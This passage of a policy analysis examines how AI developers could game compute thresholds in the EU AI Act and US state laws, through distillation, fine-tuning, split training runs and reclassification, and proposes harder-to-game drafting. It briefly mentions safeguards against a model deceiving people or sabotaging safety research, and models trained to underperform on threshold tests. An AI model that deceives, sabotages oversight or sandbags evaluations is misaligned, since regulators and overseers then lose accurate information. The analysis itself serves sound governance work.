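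The European Commission (2025) also counts the compute used to train any existing weights (a model's learned parameters) that a developer builds into a new model. A developer that expands a model therefore has to add the compute used to train the original, although the count does not adjust for the efficiency gained by expanding an existing model.

The guidelines treat distillation more leniently. A provider counts the computation used to generate private training data, including data it throws away, but not the computation used to train the teacher model. Suppose a company uses 10^26 operations to train a teacher with a trillion parameters. Generating a trillion tokens of training data with it takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^24. If training the student model takes another 7 × 10^24, the student's total is 9 × 10^24, below the European line of 10^25. If the company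 makes the generated data public, it doesn't have to count the 2 × 10^24 either, because other developers could not tell the data from the rest of the internet.

A company may still have duties for the teacher even if it never releases the teacher. The Commission regards a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product the company sells. A teacher that exists only to train a commercial student might fit that description. In the American states, training the teacher would make the company a frontier developer, but the company would owe a transparency report only when it releases a model above the line.

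When a different company does the fine-tuning, the EU's one-third rule applies. Under the formula Pistillo and Villalobos use, increasing compute by one-third lowers a model's loss by about 4 per cent, twice the smallest improvement they consider detectable. If one company trains a model with 0.9 × 10^25 operations and an independent company adds 0.29 × 10^25, neither appears to have a duty to notify the Commission, even though the total is 1.19 × 10^25. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, and it accepts that few modifications currently reach the limit.

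A company that modifies a model but cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute has to use a fixed limit, which is one-third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model. If the original took 10^26 operations, the fixed limit is a tenth of the limit that would apply if the company knew that figure, so secrecy about the original's compute makes the rule stricter for companies that modify it.

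The state laws also count computation used for later modifications, which Biden's order left unclear. They have no equivalent of the one-third rule. None of these rules counts the computation a model uses when it runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts.

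| Route | Estimated effect | EU guidelines | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | Detectable gain from about 15% more compute | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning by an independent company | The same | New provider only above one-third of the original compute | Each company could argue that only its own share counts |
| Distillation | Up to 10 times less training compute | Private training data counts; the teacher's training does not | No clause counts the teacher's training |
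| Model expansion | 20–76% less | Earlier training counts, with no adjustment for the saving | Probably counts as a material modification, with no adjustment |
| More computation at use | Up to 100 times less, or more for mathematics and coding | Does not count | Does not count |

The Commission can still designate a dangerous model that reached the market by one of the open routes, if it finds out about the model.

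The counting rules also leave room for error. A provider only has to judge that its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent, so it could report 0.8 × 10^25 operations in good faith when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25. A provider with two defensible estimates could report the lower one. It is supposed to document its method and assumptions, so the Commission could at least examine the choice.

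### Avoision beyond the compute line

A developer may also be able to argue that a rule does not apply to it at all. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) sorts possible avoision of the AI Act by what a company tries to escape, and includes only conduct that would save the company something.

- **The whole Act.** A company might add a person who nominally reviews an AI system's advice, then argue that the system is not autonomous enough to count as AI. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the rules did not cover.
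- **Particular duties, through an exemption.** A company might describe a commercial model as open source or as scientific research. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from international whaling rules.
- **A stricter category.** A company might keep a system out of the high-risk class, or arrange for another firm to count as the provider. Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that it counted as a light truck under American environmental rules.

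Staying below 10^25 operations belongs with the last of these, since a model under that line still has the basic duties of a general-purpose model. The taxonomy is useful as a checklist, but it consists mostly of predictions. In 2025, Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the Act and used episodes from other fields to show that their predictions were plausible.

Yew and colleagues wrote more than a year before the European Commission could fine anyone under the rules for general-purpose models, so companies had little reason to evade them. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models. That would matter to a start-up, but hardly to a company spending $100 million on a training run.

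### Splitting up a training run

Developers traditionally train a large model in one data centre, where thousands of chips can exchange results quickly. Newer methods need much less communication, so a developer can spread a training run across distant sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that this makes "compute structuring" easier. A developer could divide a run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a small customer.

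Splitting a training run across locations doesn't reduce its total compute, so the developer would still have the same duties under the AI Act and the state laws. To escape them, it would also have to conceal the run, which is evasion. Developers also split runs for ordinary engineering reasons. The largest runs already needed more than 100 megawatts in 2025, and few places can supply that much to one site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre. Kryś and colleagues did not know how likely anyone was to use these methods to avoid oversight.

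*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a deliberate attempt to evade a proposed international agreement that is much stricter than any existing law. The agreement would require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Rahman assumed that a well-funded developer kept every site below that size, connected the sites over ordinary internet lines and had two years to finish training.

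| Line | Cost of the hardware | Centralised compute that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations (proposed agreement) | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 operations (EU AI Act) | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 operations (California) | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that such a developer could evade all three lines. At 10^25 operations, spreading the run across sites would cost about three times as much as using one. The conclusion is weaker for the higher lines, as the last column shows. Small sites can hold only small models, so the developer would train a model that is too small for the amount of data. At California's line, it would pay $3.8 billion for a model about as good as one trained efficiently with a fifth of the compute.

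The figures come from a simulation that extends published results to much larger runs. Rahman usually assumed performance would worsen at larger scales, so better methods could lower the cost. The simulation shows the training is technically possible, but not that thousands of sites could stay secret for two years. Rahman recommends encouraging whistleblowers, tracking chips and examining company accounts, all of which would make secrecy harder.

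The result matters most for a future treaty that relies on finding hidden computers. Existing laws rely on self-reporting, so a dishonest developer would find it much easier to train in an ordinary data centre and report a lower number.

### What developers have done

Nvidia openly sold chips designed to fit export limits, but no AI developer appears to have announced that it shrank a training run to avoid a legal duty. The clearest public dispute over compliance with the new American laws is about what happens once a developer crosses a line.

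On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Days later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by not following its own safety framework. Fortune (2026) reports that the group argued a High rating required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

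OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said these safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human help. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report published with the model.

OpenAI had applied other safeguards, training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. Those measures protect against misuse by people, but the dispute was about protection against the model's own behaviour.

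OpenAI's reading adds a second condition, so a model is exempt from the safeguards if it fails to meet either one. The 2022 chip rule had the same weakness. OpenAI's clarification would be easier to accept as neutral if the company had published it before it had a model to release. Still, an allegation and an ambiguous sentence don't establish that OpenAI broke the law or wanted to avoid a duty.

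Labels can also affect when a company publishes safety information. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model. It published the model card, a summary of safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said it had already tested the model and used experimental releases to gather feedback before a full launch. Gathering feedback is a normal commercial reason for an early release, but people were using the model before outsiders could see the test results.

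The label would probably not delay the duties under the AI Act today. The Act excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, but under the Commission's guidelines a model is on the market once it is first made commercially available in the EU, even if access is free.

The Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. According to Uuk, it asked about safety incidents and how the companies had responded, not whether they had kept models below a cutoff.

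### Why public data cannot show bunching

Counting the models in Epoch AI's public list that fall just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations is an unreliable way to look for bunching, because many developers no longer publish their training compute and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two to five. A run of 0.95 × 10^26 operations, just below the American line, can therefore look the same as one of 1.9 × 10^26, almost twice the line.

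Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which Rahman cites, is 6.6 × 10^25 operations. If that is wrong by a factor of two, the true figure could be as low as 3.3 × 10^25 or as high as 1.3 × 10^26, so GPT-5 could be on either side of the American line.

These errors would hide a real cluster. Suppose about three models would normally fall between 0.8 and 1.0 × 10^26, and four more developers stop at 0.95 × 10^26 to avoid the law. With exact figures, an analyst would see seven models, and a count that high would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

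If the analyst has outside estimates, about two-thirds of which are within a factor of two of the truth, each of the four models has a 13 per cent chance of appearing in the right band and a 47 per cent chance of appearing above the line. On average the analyst would see about 3.5 models in the band, which is indistinguishable from three. So neither a flat count nor a small cluster in the public data would be evidence of whether developers are ignoring the line or avoiding it.

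Official reports are more precise, but providers have no duty to notify below the threshold, which is where bunching occurs. A provider above 10^25 FLOP has to give the Commission its compute estimate to two significant figures, with a 30 per cent margin of error, which is narrow enough to distinguish 0.95 × 10^25 from 1.9 × 10^25.

The EU can partly fill this gap because providers of smaller general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers computing resources and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request. Open-source models below 10^25 are exempt. American state officials have no routine source of computing figures for developers that have never trained a model above 10^26, even though these are the developers whose models they would most need to count.

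### The records that would settle it

A cloud company's billing records could often show whether a developer stayed under a line. At the speed Clark assumed for an H100, a run of 0.95 × 10^26 operations would take about 33 million chip-hours, and a run of 1.9 × 10^26 about 66 million. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip type and how the chips are connected, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of check as possible now.

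Bills are less useful when a training run is close to the line, because they show how long a customer used the chips but not how much of their peak speed the training achieved. If that share could be from 35 to 45 per cent, the estimate for a run of 0.95 × 10^26 would range from about 0.83 to 1.07 × 10^26, on both sides of the line. An inspector would then need the developer's training logs, which show the number of parameters and tokens, and records of any private data the developer generated. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaks its duties, which gives its requests for such records more force.

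A single cloud company's records also don't cover work done elsewhere, so an inspector would have to combine bills from every supplier to detect a training run split between them. Many of the largest developers train in their own data centres. Electricity records could show that a large site was busy, but not whether it was training a model or answering users' questions.

Counters built into the chips would be a more direct check. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner could interfere with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites estimates that tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to rely on.

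An inspector would need a developer's plans, not just these records, to learn why it chose a particular size. The EU guidelines call for providers to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run begins, so dated estimates should exist. If a company planned 1.2 × 10^25 operations, received legal advice about the line and then cut the plan to 0.95 × 10^25, the law would be the likely reason. If it cut the plan after a delay in chip deliveries, or after a smaller test model did unexpectedly well, cost or engineering would be a more likely reason.

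## Drafting a line that is harder to game

A drafter can make a line harder to game by giving developers less reason to stop below it or fewer ways to do so. Lawmakers have tried most of the available methods in tax, banking and competition law, and each has a drawback.

### A smaller jump

Phasing duties in replaces one large jump in cost with several smaller ones. In the illustrative model, when a burden of $20 million applies at 10^26 operations, developers keep their runs at the line if they would have preferred to go up to 37 per cent above it. If a legislature instead imposes duties costing $10 million at 10^26 and another $10 million at 3 × 10^26, developers who prefer runs between 1.00 and 1.25 × 10^26 stop at the lower line, and those who prefer runs between 3.00 and 3.75 × 10^26 stop at the upper one.

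With the 30 planned runs used earlier, about three developers would stop just below each of the two lines, compared with four below a single line. Phasing in the duties therefore does not reduce the number of developers who stop short of a line. It helps because only the three or so below the lower line escape every duty, while those below the upper line already carry half the burden.

The best evidence for replacing a sudden jump with a gradual increase comes from Pakistan, where bunching among wage earners almost vanished in the year that kinks replaced notches. An AI duty can work like a kink if it grows with the size of the training run, as a required number of testing hours could if it started at zero. A duty to publish a framework cannot start at zero. The state laws phase duties in roughly, by requiring the framework only from developers with high revenue. Phasing in duties weakens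 oversight of the models subject only to the first ones.

A notification band, like those in the chip rules and the US Treasury's rule on Chinese AI investments, requires a short notice from anyone just below the line. People can avoid the band too by staying below its lower edge, but in the same model, a form that costs $50,000 to prepare would lead only developers within 1.6 per cent of that edge to do so. The main expense is the staff to read the notices and act on them.

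### "And" or "or"

If a rule joins two metrics with "and", a developer escapes by staying below either one. If it joins them with "or", the developer has to stay below both. Suppose each metric alone misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly catches 10 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| One metric | 20% | 10% |
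| Both metrics, joined by "and" | 36% | 1% |
| Both metrics, joined by "or" | 4% | 19% |

These figures apply only if nobody has adjusted to the rule. Developers can avoid an "and" rule by lowering whichever metric is easier to lower, which for the A800 chip was interconnect speed.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms as "gatekeepers", has the same weakness because its numeric test combines several thresholds. RTÉ reports that Apple's iPad operating system exceeded the threshold for business users elevenfold but did not meet the full test.

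An "or" rule suits light duties, because a false alarm does little harm, while an "and" rule is easier to defend for a ban. The Treasury rule uses "or" even for its ban, which applies above 10^25 operations, or above 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological data.

### Adding up related activity

Aggregation rules counter structuring, in which a company splits its activity to stay under a cutoff, by counting the pieces together. California's SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to a developer's own, and the rule on remote access to chips counts linked data centres together. It is hard to decide which pieces belong together, especially when unaffiliated companies train the same model in turn.

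*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that under California's vetoed SB 1047, a covered model would have become a new covered model once someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. A company could have avoided this by stopping at 2.9 × 10^25. Counting all the training a model has received, whichever company did it, would remove that option. The last company would then need figures from the earlier ones, so the rule should require each company to pass on a running total.

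### Where to put the line, and a rule about purpose

In *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, the tax scholar David Weisbach (1999) argues that lawmakers should draw lines where people find them hard to avoid. His example is the American distinction between corporations, whose profits the government taxes twice, and partnerships, whose profits it taxes once. The old test for telling them apart had four factors, including central management and unlimited life. Businesses could change these at will, so they paid lawyers to help them qualify as partnerships on paper.

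In the 1990s the Treasury changed the test to whether the public could trade shares in the business. A company that needs public investors cannot easily give up public trading. Even so, some businesses found a new way around the rules through "hybrid" entities, which counted as corporations abroad and partnerships at home.

Weisbach (2000), in *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law*, adds that the law should generally treat an item like its closest substitutes. By this principle, if customers would accept a distilled model in place of its teacher, its developer should have the same duties as the teacher's developer, regardless of how much compute was used to train the distilled model. New York's original RAISE Act took this approach by covering models distilled from frontier models.

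A purpose-based anti-abuse rule lets officials disregard a step that someone took mainly to stay below the line, even if the drafter did not foresee the arrangement. Weisbach (2002), in *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines*, finds that such rules make a tax system more efficient by making taxable income respond less to tax. But they identify avoidance imperfectly, so some people restructure their schemes to escape them. Weisbach would strengthen a rule until the gain from strengthening it further equals the added cost of administering it.

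It is hard to prove that an AI developer meant to evade a cutoff, because developers also distil models and train in stages for ordinary reasons. Officials who infer intent from a number can punish innocent people, as they did when they seized the Dehko family's lawful deposits. A safer rule would require evidence of intent, such as a training plan that changed after legal advice, and would impose only the duties the developer had avoided. Anti-abuse rules also give companies less advance notice of what is covered, as Commerce Secretary Raimondo's warning about chips redesigned around a "cut line" did.

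### Presumptions and designation

The exact figure of 10^25 operations matters less because the AI Act treats it as a presumption, which a provider can rebut under Article 52 with evidence that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the European Commission designates a model on other grounds, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

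Annex XIII of the Act lists grounds for designating a model that falls below the line, including its size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users. According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

The Digital Markets Act has a similar structure and a longer record. In November 2025 Apple reported that its advertising and maps services had passed the thresholds, but argued that neither was an important gateway between businesses and customers. The European Commission agreed ten weeks later, according to its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

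The Commission has also used its power to designate gatekeepers below the thresholds, first for the iPad system, as Pinsent Masons' *European Commission makes first ‘qualitative’ designation under Digital Markets Act* reports. In November 2025 it began investigating the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, and it took until June 2026 to reach a preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers. If it confirms that view, the companies will have six more months to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026).

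At that speed, an AI developer could replace a model before the new duties took effect. Designation also makes the law less predictable, and it works only if officials know the model exists. A notification band would help officials learn about models, and a deadline for decisions would limit the delay.

### Inspection

When inspections are random, developers can't prepare for a known date, as American counties did by cutting pollution on monitored days. A regulator could pick several developers at random each year and compare their training logs with their cloud bills. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to get access to models for evaluation, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes, and the Illinois law adds yearly outside audits. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would put independent examiners inside the companies,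 as the government does with major banks.

Inspection deters little if the penalty is small. In the illustrative model, complying costs $20 million, while California's maximum fines for ten violations total only $10 million, so a company would save money by hiding a training run even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's fines deter large companies more because they rise with turnover.

Inspection can also discourage companies from producing the information that inspectors look for. In a theoretical model by Leitner and Yilmaz (2019), a bank can produce several risk models and choose which to show its regulator, and closer monitoring leads the bank to produce less information. An AI developer that expects inspectors to read every internal test might similarly run fewer tests, so a law that provides for inspection should also set a minimum amount of testing.

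### Keeping the number current

A formula can update a line automatically, without lobbying, but the legislature must first decide whether the line represents a level of ability or the frontier. If training methods improve at the pace cited earlier, a line of 10^26 operations that represents a level of ability should fall to about 4 × 10^25 after a year. A line that represents the frontier should rise to between 4 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 in the same year, if the largest runs keep growing as fast as they did until 2024. The two formulas would then differ by a factor of at least ten.

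Developers can also influence a formula. If the line followed the largest reported run, one company could raise it for everyone by training a single huge model. A formula can move the line by accident too, as SB 1047's cost condition would have done.

Discretion lets officials consider all the evidence, but it also lets them do nothing. The European Commission has no deadline for deciding on the 10^25 threshold and has not changed it despite almost two years of pressure. California requires a yearly review, but the legislature still has to pass any change.

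A reasonable compromise is to require the regulator to keep or change the number by a fixed date and publish its reasons. The law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses the date, because opponents of the rule gain from delay if the number expires, and supporters of the old number gain if it stays. A new number should apply only to training runs that begin some months later, so that developers keep their advance notice.

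### Should regulators hide the test?

Nobody can aim just below a line without knowing how the regulator measures it. The most developed argument about keeping such measurements secret concerns the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. For years the Federal Reserve published only a broad description of its models. Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, warned in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks take risks in areas the models measured poorly.

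Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, study this problem with a model in which a bank knows more than its regulator about a risky asset. Suppose the bank gains $10 million if it buys the asset and passes the test, and loses $10 million if it buys the asset and fails. It will buy only if it expects a better than even chance of passing. The chances are:

| Asset | Hard test | Easy test |
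|---|---|---|
| Risky but good for society | 40% | 70% |
| Risky and bad for society | 10% | 30% |

When the test is secret, the bank buys only the good asset if the test is easy and neither asset if it is hard, in which case society loses a good investment. But if the regulator reveals its assessment in advance, the bank buys any asset that will pass, which under the easy test includes the bad one 30 per cent of the time. Leitner and Williams conclude that a regulator that can freely adjust the pass mark does better with full secrecy than with full disclosure.

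That result has limits. Partial disclosure can do better still, especially when banks are eager to take risks, and full disclosure beats secrecy if one pass mark has to fit very different banks. The regulator must also commit publicly to a rule for passing and failing banks. In the model, the banks know the pass mark, and only the regulator's assessment is secret.

The first argument for disclosure is fair notice. Banks complained that they could prepare as well as possible and still fail. Leitner and Williams cite evidence that uncertainty about mortgage regulation led banks to lend less. In a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Guynn objects that much of what is called gaming is compliance. A driver who does 74.9 where the limit is 75 is obeying the law. Guynn finds the worry about misleading test results more persuasive, but does not think it justifies secrecy.

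Accountability is another reason to disclose a test. Business groups sued over the Federal Reserve's secret models, claiming that the models violated the law on agency rulemaking. Hintze (2026) reports that the groups also blamed the models for volatile results. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability* reports that in October 2025 the Federal Reserve voted six to one to propose publishing its models for comment. The change shows how hard it is for an agency to defend a secret test with costly consequences. Whether disclosure is harmless is still unknown, since banks have yet to respond to the published models.

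Tax audits offer one model for deciding what to keep secret and what to publish. The US Internal Revenue Service scores tax returns with an undisclosed formula and uses the scores only to help choose which returns to audit. A taxpayer who knew the formula could adjust a false return to avoid attention. Published law still determines how much tax each person owes, and taxpayers can appeal.

Like an audit formula, the classified AI benchmark has a cutoff that creates no legal duty when reached, but the government has also kept the standard itself secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that in August 2026 the White House would not say what the finished testing framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. After the group Protect Democracy sued, the government released 132 pages of records, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret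 US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, said revealed the framework only "very partly".

Developers therefore cannot plan around the benchmark. Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no deadline for the government to reply and gives developers little ability to challenge a result. The firm also considers a covered model a strong candidate for export controls, so the label could hurt developers even though the program is voluntary. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objects that developers who decline the program can still be given the label. A worried developer might hold back abilities that would help defenders, much as a bank facing a secret test avoids good investments.

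There is more reason to keep the test questions secret than the cutoff, because secrecy keeps the questions out of training data. Publishing the cutoff reveals much less, since a developer that has not seen the questions cannot tell exactly what its model will score. The research on bank stress tests also offers little support for hiding the cutoff, because it assumes that banks know the pass mark.

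The NSA could therefore publish the harm it is worried about, the number of tasks, the rule for counting successes and the cutoff, while keeping the tasks classified. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is trying something similar with a public program that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

Outside assessors with security clearance could provide some accountability for the part that stays secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and apply it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the models before the agencies decide. This would take longer, but the centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff. If Congress attached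 duties to the label, developers would have more reason to game the test and a stronger claim to be given notice and a chance to appeal.

### Metrics other than compute

The 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy, by experts whom Governor Newsom had convened, grouped possible thresholds by the developer's size, the cost of development, the model's abilities and its effect on the world. It favoured combining compute with other metrics over relying on any single one. Each metric becomes available at a different time and invites its own kind of gaming:

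| Metric | When the figure is available | Likely ways to game it | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Distil a larger model, or use more computation when the model runs | Early notice |
| Development cost | During development | Move spending to a partner or a general research budget | Sparing small developers |
| Revenue | After the year ends | Delay a contract, or have customers pay suppliers directly | Sparing small developers |
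| Test scores | After training | Choose a weak set-up, or train the model to underperform | Choosing safeguards |
| Reach | After release | Sell through resellers, or split users between versions | Harms from mass use |

Reach is the number of people who interact directly with a model. A study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, proposes using it as another sign of systemic risk. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, providers would report their user numbers every month. The argument is that a popular model with a slight bias could mislead millions of people even if it isn't especially capable. The study accepts that the change would bring more companies under the rules and require regulators to develop new expertise.

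Companies rarely want to lose users, so few would shrink to stay below a threshold based on user numbers, but changing who counts as a user is easier. Meta removed business users from Facebook Marketplace and then asked the European Commission to stop regulating Marketplace under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission agreed in April 2025 after finding that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 active business users in 2024. The Commission does not describe this as gaming, and the change was real, but it shows that a company will alter a service to get below a user threshold.

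An AI developer would have easier ways to avoid a threshold based on user numbers. It could sell access through one cloud company, so that thousands of businesses count as a single customer, or split 12 million users between two versions so that each falls below a threshold of 10 million. A drafter could respond by counting the reseller's customers and adding together the users of similar versions. The number of users would still be the wrong metric for weapons risks, because one user can be enough to cause a disaster.

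### Redrafting the 10^26 line

A new version of the state laws could combine these devices as follows:

1. A developer that plans to use more than 5 × 10^25 operations sends the regulator a one-page notice before training.
2. Above 10^26, it runs a published list of safety tests, publishes a report and reports serious incidents.
3. Above 3 × 10^26, or if a test result reaches a published trigger, it also follows a public safety framework and pays for a yearly outside audit.
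4. The total includes all training of the model, by any company. A model distilled from a covered one has the same duties if it performs about as well.
5. The regulator can designate a smaller model or exempt a larger one. It gives written reasons and decides within 45 working days.
6. The regulator disregards any step that a developer took mainly to stay below a number.
7. Outside inspectors check developers chosen at random, including some that have sent only a notice. Maximum fines rise with revenue.
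8. The regulator keeps or changes each number once a year, with published reasons. Changes apply to runs that start at least six months later.

If the duties at 10^26 cost $10 million instead of $20 million, the range of runs that stop below the line would shrink from 37 to 25 per cent. That would change the decision for only about one of 30 planned runs. The counting rule and the power to designate would probably matter more, because they apply to developers that get below the line without building a less dangerous model.

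The redraft drops the $500 million revenue test, which a company with rich investors and few customers can escape. On Clark's figures, a run of 3 × 10^26 operations costs about $312 million, so a developer that can afford one can also afford an audit. The main drawback is that a large company would no longer have to publish a framework if its model fell between the two compute lines and reached no trigger. The test trigger also gives developers a reason to seek low scores, so the regulator should fix the test set-ups in advance and count the highest result.

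### A checklist for any proposed number

- What does the number stand for, and what evidence or calculation produced it?
- Does the rule state the unit, the period and what counts towards the total?
- Can people tell before they act which side of the line they will be on?
- How much does crossing cost, and how far would someone shrink to avoid it?
- What is the cheapest way to get below the line without reducing the danger?
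- Who holds a record of the metric that the regulated company does not control?
- What can the regulator do about a dangerous case below the line, or a harmless one above it?
- Who must reconsider the number, by what date, and what happens if they do nothing?
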